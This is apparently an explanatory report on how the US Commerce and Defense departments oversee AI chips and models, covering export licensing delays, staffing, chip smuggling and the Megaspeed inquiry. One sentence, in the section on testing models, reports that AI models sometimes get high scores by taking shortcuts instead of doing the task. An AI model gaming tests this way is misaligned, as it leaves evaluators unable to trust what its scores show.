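# The capacity of the US Defense and Commerce departments to oversee AI and semiconductors

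## What the two departments oversee and what capacity means

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence or for the chips it runs on. Two executive departments do most of the federal government's work of judging both. The Department of Commerce decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, pursues the people who smuggle them, and tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time of their release. The Department of Defense buys and uses AI, tests the weapons that contain it, and advises Commerce on export licences. (Since September 2025 the administration has also called it the Department of War, as a secondary name.)

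Both departments began overseeing AI with institutions built for other purposes. Commerce's export controllers had spent decades regulating machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals, while Defense's testers had worked on ships, missiles and aircraft. In October 2022 Commerce restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Members of Congress, auditors and some of the officials in charge have since asked whether the staff can keep up.

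### The Commerce Department

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute, from 1979, had lapsed, and presidents had used emergency economic powers to keep the controls in force, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

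The 2018 act gave the export control system a permanent legal basis and added to BIS's duties. Together with Defense, Energy and State, the bureau must identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and control their export, after inviting public comment. It must also try to get the international export control groups to adopt the same controls. The act also covers some activities by Americans that involve no shipment of goods, so consulting for a foreign military intelligence service without permission can be illegal. It gave BIS agents wider investigative powers, including border searches and undercover operations. Congress sets the bureau's funding separately each year.

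Inside BIS, Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications. Its officers refer an application to Defense, Energy and State, and each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up to the interagency Operating Committee. Kendler (2024), then head of Export Administration, told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that reviewers weigh the technology, the country, the buyer, the other parties to the deal and the stated use. A main concern is diversion, in which the goods end up with someone other than the buyer named on the application.

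Export Enforcement, one of the two halves of the Bureau of Industry and Security, investigates violations of export controls. Its special agents are sworn police officers who can make arrests, carry out search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods leaving the country, according to the bureau's *BIS leadership and offices*. Its analysts check the backgrounds of foreign buyers for the licensing officers.

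A third office, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which BIS added in 2022, oversees foreign technology coming into American supply chains. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, said the office works heavily on cars. Its main rule bars foreign adversaries' software from new passenger vehicles starting in model year 2027, and their connected hardware starting in model year 2030. Kessler said BIS would consider rules for other sectors later.

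A different agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handles Commerce's work on AI models. NIST takes measurements and writes standards, but it has no enforcement arm. It houses the government's centre for testing frontier models, which began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 the centre got a third name, based on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. This report uses CAISI for the centre under any of these names.

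According to NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign models. Lutnick remade the centre by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would instead write an AI centre at NIST into law.

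### The Defense Department

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) handles the Defense Department's part in export licensing. According to a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, a DTSA analyst gathers the views of the military departments, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office, then enters the department's position in a shared database. The agency divides its reviewers by technology. Its *DTSA Export Control Directorate IPT Divisions* lists one contact line for manned aircraft alone and another for semiconductors together with cyber, land and sea systems. DTSA also leads the department's review of arms exports, which the State Department licenses (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

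In February 2026 the Defense Department moved DTSA under its acquisition chief, alongside the agency that handles arms sales to allies. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026) said the move would bring earlier attention to technology security in weapons programmes and faster sales. Those aims can conflict, since reviewers whose job includes recommending refusals now answer to an official charged with selling more. The effect on chip licences is hard to predict because the sales are of weapons.

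The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Defense Department's adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, established in 2018, which the CDAO replaced after a December 2021 memo. The office leads data and AI strategy and policy, builds shared digital infrastructure, and spreads tools that have worked in one part of the department to others.

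Each military service has its own operational testers, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, who judge whether weapons work by trying them in realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use them. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees those trials independently of the services and reports to the Secretary and Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

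### Authority, capacity and five questions

Authority is the legal power to require something of a company or another agency. Capacity is the staff, skills, money, equipment and information that an agency needs to do a task. An agency can have one without the other. For example, a statute that gives an agency more powers does not by itself fix a shortage of engineers.

Export Enforcement has ample authority, including the power to arrest smugglers and seize shipments. But Kessler told the House committee in July 2026 that its agents had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He asked Congress to increase it from 299 positions to 669. Kessler had reason to stress the shortage because he was defending a budget request, and GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan for determining how many positions it needs. Still, his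 statement is some evidence of a real shortage, since agency heads seldom volunteer that their investigators cannot get through their cases, especially in testimony that otherwise celebrates record penalties.

CAISI's staff know how to test AI models, and in 2026 they assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its developer had released for anyone to download. But the centre's agreements with American developers are voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed one breaks no agreement by declining to share an unreleased model. A worrying test result does not by itself oblige anyone to hold a model back. The centre's capacity is also modest, with funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

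Whenever one of these agencies has had to judge a chip, a model or a weapon, the same questions help to locate what went right or wrong:

1. Did the agency have the legal authority to act?
2. Did it have enough qualified staff?
3. Did it have the money and equipment?
4. Did it have the information?
5. Could its experts' findings reach the people who made the decision?

Access to information can matter as much as headcount and budgets, which public debate usually focuses on. A qualified engineer with enough time still cannot judge a sale if the background report on the buyer is in another agency's computer system. Defense and Energy reviewers complained to GAO about this problem.

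The path from expert to decision-maker is harder to measure, as the example of the CDAO shows. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that his office could move much more quickly with the department's innovation offices under one chief.

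Both may be right, since delivering tools quickly is different from influencing senior decisions. At least one precedent supports Shanahan on influence. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

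### Why chips and models are hard to judge

A licensing officer can infer a good deal about how a rocket motor will be used from the motor itself, because it has few civilian uses, few buyers and specifications that stay the same for years. An AI chip is harder to assess this way, because the same processor can train a shopping recommender or a system for picking military targets. Kendler told the Senate that export controls generally try to block military uses while allowing civilian ones, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the line between its commercial and defence industries. The US government has responded by controlling goods that are predominantly commercial. Reviewers then have to judge the buyer, the middlemen and the likely end use, which requires intelligence reporting and knowledge of corporate ownership as well as engineering.

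The performance limits in chip rules also have to change, because manufacturers can design new products to fall just below them. Commerce revised its October 2022 limits after a year, partly in response to evasion. In 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, which companies could previously export without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The government needs people who understand each new generation of chips well enough to judge whether the old limit still works.

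AI models may have no dependable data sheet. ABC News drew a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. A second crash test of the same car will go much like the first, but what an AI model can do depends on how the tester words the request, which tools the model has and how long it may work. A failure to find a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. Models also sometimes get a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, and CAISI has published research on this kind of cheating. Military testers also worry that a software update after a trial can leave troops with an untested system.

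### How an agency gets people and money

Congress votes most of this money one fiscal year at a time. If Congress is late, a stopgap law usually keeps agencies funded at the previous year's level. Without one, much of their work stops. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the 43-day shutdown in late 2025 slowed licence reviews at Commerce and its partner agencies. The amount requested is also a poor guide to the amount received. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) included at least $158 million for Export Enforcement, but Kessler later gave the unit's actual figure for that year as $122 million.

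Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps each, plus a supplement that varies by area. The law caps combined pay at $197,200 in 2026. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Lead Export Control Analyst* (2026), a vacancy at the top grade for someone to lead a team on sensitive export cases, offered $169,279 to $197,200. In the Washington area, roughly the upper half of that grade's steps hit the cap, so a senior expert can gain years of experience without a raise. Leading chip and AI companies can pay people with the same skills several times as much.

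Hiring rules further limit the pool of candidates. Another USAJOBS notice, for engineers and scientists to review technology transfers for DTSA, was open only to current permanent federal employees and certain groups with special eligibility, including some veterans and military spouses. A chip designer who had worked only in industry and belonged to none of these groups could not apply. Federal applicants needed a year at the grade below. Whoever was hired had to obtain a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted programmes. For the engineering posts, a computer science degree could count as a related qualification, but usually only with at least a year of supervised professional engineering work.

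Special hiring authorities are meant to get around some of these obstacles. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates when qualified people are scarce. Defense can also appoint "highly qualified experts" for limited terms. These authorities vary by agency, and they speed up hiring more reliably than they close the pay gap.

An agency can also use outside staff. Commerce hired a contractor to work out how many people its supply-chain office needed. Scale, a private AI company, built a test of the chemistry risks of AI models through a partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Outside staff can bring skills the government could not hire in time, though an agency still needs someone of its own who can judge whether the test is good.

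Borrowing staff is quicker still. One agency can lend an employee to another, and under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations can lend people too. But moving staff within the government takes them away from another office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The move might bring technical knowledge closer to the President, but it would also take three experienced people out of a small testing centre that had no permanent director.

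## Export licences for chips: staff, workload and delays

Commerce and Defense work most closely together on export licensing. It is also the best-documented part of their oversight of chips, because regulations set a deadline for every stage, BIS counts the applications, and GAO has audited the process. Companies now wait much longer for decisions than they did in 2023. Officials and exporters disagree about how much staff shortages contribute to the delays.

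### How an application moves through the government

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Malaysian-owned data centres because BIS extended its chip controls to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

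The company files online and names the chips, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing applications, the review period starts when the bureau registers the application. A licensing officer then has nine days for a first screening. The officer checks that the company has classified the chips correctly and asks for any missing documents. If the sale doesn't need a licence, the officer returns the application. Otherwise the officer can decide it or refer it to Defense, Energy and State at the same time.

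The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also check on a buyer abroad before deciding on a licence, but it seldom does. It counted 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, against 1,786 checks after goods had shipped. With some 30,000 applications a year, reviewers nearly always judge a buyer from documents and intelligence reports.

Each reviewing department has 30 days to respond. Defense mainly reviews goods controlled for national security or regional stability, which include advanced chips. A department that wants to refuse a sale must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it doesn't respond in time, the rules treat it as having no objection, so Defense loses its say when an overworked reviewer misses the deadline.

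A department can also agree to a sale on conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce appointee, considers their recommendations and decides alone. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal, and an official in a Senate-confirmed post must make the appeal. Appeals go to two higher bodies in turn, each of which decides by majority vote. The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit on the second, whose decisions can be appealed to the President.

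| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | BIS licensing officer | 9 | 9 |
| Outside review | Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, from Commerce | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
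| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the secretaries | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Any dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the period within which BIS must resolve an application or send it to the President. This period pauses while the applicant answers questions, officials check the buyer abroad, or a foreign government gives assurances about how the goods will be used, so a licence can lawfully take more than 90 calendar days.

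If BIS intends to refuse the Malaysian sale, it must tell the company why and allow 20 days for a reply. If it approves the sale, the licence covers only the chips, uses and parties in the application. A false statement in the application voids the licence, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

### More applications for the same number of positions

GAO audited this system from February 2024 to June 2025. The auditors reviewed a decade of BIS budget requests and workload records, interviewed officials in all four departments, and compared the bureau's planning with the federal personnel office's guide.

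Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled from fiscal 2013 to 2024, a rise of 52% after inflation. The number of funded positions grew from 403 to 585, but Export Administration, which handles licensing, gained only one, going from 217 to 218. Of the 182 added positions, 104 went to the new office for foreign technology in supply chains and 76 to Export Enforcement.

BIS's workload grew over roughly the same period. It processed 24,782 licence applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, a rise of 53%. It added 185 parties to the Entity List, which names restricted foreign parties, in fiscal 2013 and 465 in fiscal 2023. Some other tasks shrank. For example, requests to classify a product fell by a third.

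Export Administration had about 114 applications for each position in 2013 and about 174 a decade later. The comparison is rough because the later figure divides 2023 applications by 2024 positions, 14 of those positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and many of the unit's staff write rules or do other work. GAO also noted that BIS's figures leave out how long each task takes. An application to export rifle scopes, whose licensing BIS took over from the State Department in 2020, counts the same as one to export thousands of AI chips.

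Nobody has published a sound estimate of how many licensing officers BIS needs. The bureau last studied its whole workload in 2016, as the basis for a five-year budget strategy. GAO found no mention of that strategy in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS officials could not say what had happened to it because the staff involved had left. In March 2024 Commerce drew up a new assessment that called for more enforcement and technical experts. GAO asked for the model behind the assessment's numbers but did not receive it. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS described them as highly preliminary.

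BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual budget request. A five-year plan is hard to follow when Congress may freeze the budget in any year, but it would also help the bureau argue against a freeze. BIS gave GAO no analysis to support the number of positions it had asked Congress for each year.

GAO recommended that BIS write a long-term workforce plan, give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing conditions they had recommended, and agree written guidance with them on how to use conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. All four remain open, and in May 2026 Commerce had no progress to report on the workforce plan.

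### Separate records and missing conditions

BIS officers process applications in an unclassified system called CUESS. Their counterparts at Defense, Energy and State use Defense's classified system, USXPORTS. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on its own classified website, and it emails further material to the departments before they meet to settle a dispute.

Officials told GAO that only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy could open that website. Because BIS did not copy the background reports into USXPORTS, an Energy reviewer might not know that a report on the buyer existed. Some reviewers got around this by recommending denial to force a dispute, during which all the parties get more information. This takes up a committee's time on a case that a shared file might have settled, and it makes the departments look more divided than they are.

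BIS accepted that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It suggested either letting documents pass from CUESS into USXPORTS or building a new portal for classified material, and said Defense was responsible for adding new sharing features to USXPORTS. Defense officials replied that USXPORTS was supposed to be every agency's official database, but that BIS did not use it that way. BIS had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its computer systems, but Congress passed a stopgap that held the bureau at its 2024 funding.

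Defense officials also complained that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions on three of these only repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses that were not part of the sale. It cited a memorandum on standard conditions that it had sent to the departments in 2014. Defense officials said the two departments' leaders agreed that the memorandum did not let BIS act alone.

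The known removals affected only seven of tens of thousands of licences, and GAO did not report that any of them led to a diversion. If BIS's description is right, the missing conditions may have made no practical difference. But Defense's reviewers found the removals by accident, while looking up old licences as precedents for new ones, so there may be others. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such conditions to the dispute process instead of deleting them. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because in all seven cases BIS had deleted the conditions after the dispute process finished.

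### Why decisions slowed after 2023

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023. In calendar 2025 it took 62 days, while processing about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. Critics often compare these two averages. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the increase "stark" in a letter and asked whether staff losses had caused it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

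The comparison omits calendar 2024, when the average processing time had already reached 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). That was under the Biden administration and before the recent departures. BIS gave no reason for the increase. Its figures cover only applications it has processed, so one that sits undecided for a year doesn't affect the average until BIS closes it. A growing backlog of difficult cases could therefore leave the official figure almost unchanged.

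There is good evidence of a backlog of licence applications. BIS told licensing officers to suspend all processing soon after the Trump administration took office, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation (also published as Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*). A person familiar with the matter said the pause lasted months, and Bloomberg examined photographs of an officer's written procedures that showed it in effect in March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reports that a BIS official acknowledged in June 2025 that applications were taking longer than usual. By August, two sources said that thousands of applications were stalled, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

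BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a loss of 19%, according to federal personnel data cited in a Transport Topics investigation. The investigation, which also drew on more than 20 people familiar with the bureau, used LinkedIn profiles and the bureau's website to calculate that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 staff had left. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

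Staff losses alone do not explain the delays. Even if BIS had replaced no one who left, about 175 people in Export Administration would have handled the 30,500 applications of 2025, or roughly 174 each. That is about the same workload as in fiscal 2023, when decisions took 38 days. But the bureau also lost experience, which is harder to replace than headcount. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked there for ten years or more, and an officer new to chips will need longer to tell a routine sale from a suspicious one.

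The way BIS approves licences also changed. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he had a computer system for doing so. Previous under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications. BIS handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day, so spending two minutes on each would take an under secretary four hours a day. When companies complained of delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. Sources also said that Lutnick often demanded the final word. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cited former officials who spoke of "micromanaging" during Lutnick's tenure.

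Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said the administration's closer control had not caused a backlog. The person also said that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. A White House spokesman defended the "hands-on approach" and said the days of "rubberstamping" sensitive decisions were over.

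The same person blamed the fall in licences processed, which Bloomberg put at roughly 25% in 2025, partly on the 43-day government shutdown and partly on a 15% drop in applications. If applications fell by 15% and BIS then lost 43 days, or 12% of the year, its output would fall by almost exactly a quarter. This calculation overstates the shutdown's effect, because reviews slowed but did not stop entirely, and some companies may have stopped applying because of the delays. The official explanation still probably accounts for most of the drop in output, but it explains much less about why particular applications have waited for a year.

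### What exporters report

Companies report far longer waits than BIS does. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to association figures cited in the Transport Topics investigation. The person who spoke for the bureau's side replied that such exports need a licence only if the chips could go into missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76 days cover an unusually sensitive group of sales, and comparing them with the 38-day average for all goods in 2023 overstates how much waits have grown.

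The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22% said their licences typically arrived within the 90-day limit. Some said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked staff with enough technical knowledge of semiconductors. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications, an expense that a small company might not be able to afford.

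Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. Several said that BIS finished reviewing their China applications, then held them at the last step until its leaders settled on a policy. Hiring more licensing officers would not speed up these held applications. But the other companies also waited well beyond 90 days, so holds on China sales cannot be the only cause of the delays.

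In July the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, ran its own survey. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration. 30% said that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to at least a moderate extent, compared with 47% for the other reviewing agencies, such as Defense's technology security office. This suggests that companies see Commerce as the main bottleneck.

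Each survey had only 31 usable responses, and some companies may have answered both. CSIS distributed its questionnaire through three industry associations and warned that firms with bad experiences were more likely to reply. The companies also have money at stake, and more than a third of those in the business council's survey reported losing at least tens of millions of dollars because of delayed licences. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to the average wait, but they are better evidence that some applications take a very long time, which is possible even if BIS's average is correct.

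Over half of respondents to the business council's survey also found communication from licensing officers unreliable, and 38% objected to the Bureau of Industry and Security's growing use of is-informed letters, in which it tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a named product. The bureau says its exporter helpline answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. The complaints and the helpline figures may both be accurate, because helpline staff can explain the rules without being able to say when a particular licence will come.

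### The affiliates rule

Licensing staff also need rules they can apply. The Entity List has long had an obvious gap, because a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* notes that the rule counted indirect ownership and applied worldwide. Exporters, and the officials reviewing their applications, would have had to trace the owners of buyers around the world.

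Career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed that account. Within days of the rule, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and cited the rule partly to justify them. The two governments then agreed a truce in which China suspended its new controls in exchange for a one-year suspension of the affiliates rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Treasury secretary announced the American side of the deal in a television interview.

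In November 2026 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule again, until 10 January 2027. BIS suspended the rule for diplomatic reasons, and might well have had to do so even if it had been better staffed. But if the warning happened as described, the bureau's experts had identified a practical problem and their advice did not affect the decision.

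The chip rule that now covers Malaysia also came from outside the bureau. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, but did not say why. BIS may have had too few rule-writers of its own, or the White House may have preferred to rely on others. BIS's licensing officers still have to carry out the rule, which will probably bring them more applications.

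### Proposals for faster and better decisions

GAO's workforce plan would cost little and would give Congress a staffing number to fund or refuse. The history of the 2016 plan suggests that the new plan would also need a safeguard against neglect, such as a legal requirement to update it with each budget request.

A shared set of records might do more good for its cost than any other reform. It would save existing staff time, and reviewers would no longer have to recommend a denial just to see a file. But classified reports cannot go into an unclassified system, so sharing them would require funding a classified system that BIS officers can use as easily as Defense's reviewers can. Commerce and Defense would first have to agree on which of them is responsible for it.

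CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers, especially people who know semiconductors. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million in emergency funds that Congress had approved for BIS, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (April 2025). BIS's budget then rose by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement posts. The bureau aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. Its fiscal 2027 request also focuses on enforcement and does not mention the licence backlog, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

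New officers would also do little to reduce delays if their finished work had to wait for the under secretary. CSIS therefore suggests letting career staff decide more of the routine and low-risk cases, so that senior officials can concentrate on the sensitive ones. This would cost almost nothing and need no new law, but it would reverse the closer control that the administration regards as an improvement.

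According to a summary by Congress Docket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to decide each application it covers within 90 days. If BIS missed that deadline, it would have to provide a status update with reasons by day 120. The bill would also require reviewers with relevant expertise. BIS already has a 90-day limit that it does not always meet, so another might change little. An agency short of engineers can also meet a deadline by refusing or approving applications it has not studied.

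The bill's reporting rules look more useful. Every quarter, BIS would have to report to two congressional committees the average and median processing times by country and product type, along with the number of applications pending for 90 days or more and the reasons for the delays. Those figures would show the stalled cases that the present average leaves out. GAO would also audit the process for bottlenecks.

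*Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would set up technical advisory committees. BIS already has six such committees, made up of outside experts who advise it on where to set technical limits. It has reportedly cut most of their work since 2025, and half of the respondents in the business council's survey named the lack of meetings as a problem. The committees are a cheap source of knowledge about chips, but many of their members work for companies that want to sell chips, so BIS still needs engineers who can tell when the advice is self-interested.

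All these proposals assume that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is too slow. In 2023 Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained instead that it approved too many sales of sensitive technology to China. BIS approved 85% of all applications that year. The rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since companies seldom spend money on applications they expect to lose, and reviewers can attach conditions to risky sales. The figures for blacklisted companies are more informative. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for sales to the Chinese technology firms SMIC and Huawei. BIS granted 16 such licences between April and December 2025.

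A law of August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on certain export licence applications involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) expects those applications to take longer at the "chronically understaffed" Bureau of Industry and Security, though he thinks attention from Congress could eventually bring the bureau more money.

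Closer review takes more hours per application, so with its current staff BIS cannot satisfy both the critics who want closer review and those who want faster decisions unless it spends less time on easy cases. Delegating easy cases to career officers would free time for harder ones, such as a large chip sale to an unfamiliar buyer. Defense could help by waiving its review of more low-risk categories, as the regulations already allow.

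## Chip smuggling: the Megaspeed inquiry and export enforcement

Licensing officers see only the sales that companies declare. Export Enforcement is responsible for finding chips that travel by other routes, and its 299 positions cover every kind of controlled good.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. By mid-November 2026 the current administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Those charges make it hard to maintain the claim Nvidia's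 chief executive made in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

### How chips reach China and how investigators find them

Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Manufacturers such as the American firm Super Micro Computer build them into servers, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, data-centre operators and distributors. American export law applies to each resale, even if the chips were made in Taiwan and never enter the United States, but Nvidia knows less about where the chips are each time they are resold.

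In the simplest kind of diversion, a company outside China orders servers, names itself or a local data centre as the user, and forwards the servers to China. A real data centre can also buy more servers than it installs and pass on the rest. Some Chinese companies avoid smuggling by renting chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. Export controls developed to control shipments, and rented chips are not shipped to China, so for years Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

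American customs records cover only part of this trade, since many servers go straight from Asian factories to Asian buyers. Investigators also need sellers' records, help from foreign customs agencies, and tips. They can then compare a buyer's purchases with the power supply of its data centre. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need roughly 10 megawatts, before cooling. If the buyer's data centre has only a 2-megawatt supply, most of the servers are probably somewhere else. Checking hundreds of buyers this way takes analysts who know the hardware and can get the sales figures, and software that matches records across companies.

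An end-use check, in which someone visits or contacts the buyer, can test what the records suggest. BIS made 1,786 such checks after shipment in fiscal 2025, on goods of all kinds. Officers posted to American embassies do many of the checks and generally need the host government's cooperation. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security counted one such officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

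Inspectors can also be fooled. In a case against people who worked for Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the conspirators passed American inspections with "dummy" servers, replicas of machines they had already sent to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who counts racks and reads labels could easily pass a good replica. Switching the machines on and running a test program would expose it, but that takes longer and requires technical training. More inspections without such tests would therefore do little to prevent this deception.

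### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company based in Singapore. The public account of its case comes partly from official documents and partly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

The Commerce and Justice departments described the early part of the inquiry in their joint statement of 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, but the two departments did not say when.

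In November 2026 the New York Times reported unnamed officials' account of what happened after the visit. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, marks which claims rest on such sources. According to the timeline, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials in August 2025, saying that Kessler, the under secretary, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

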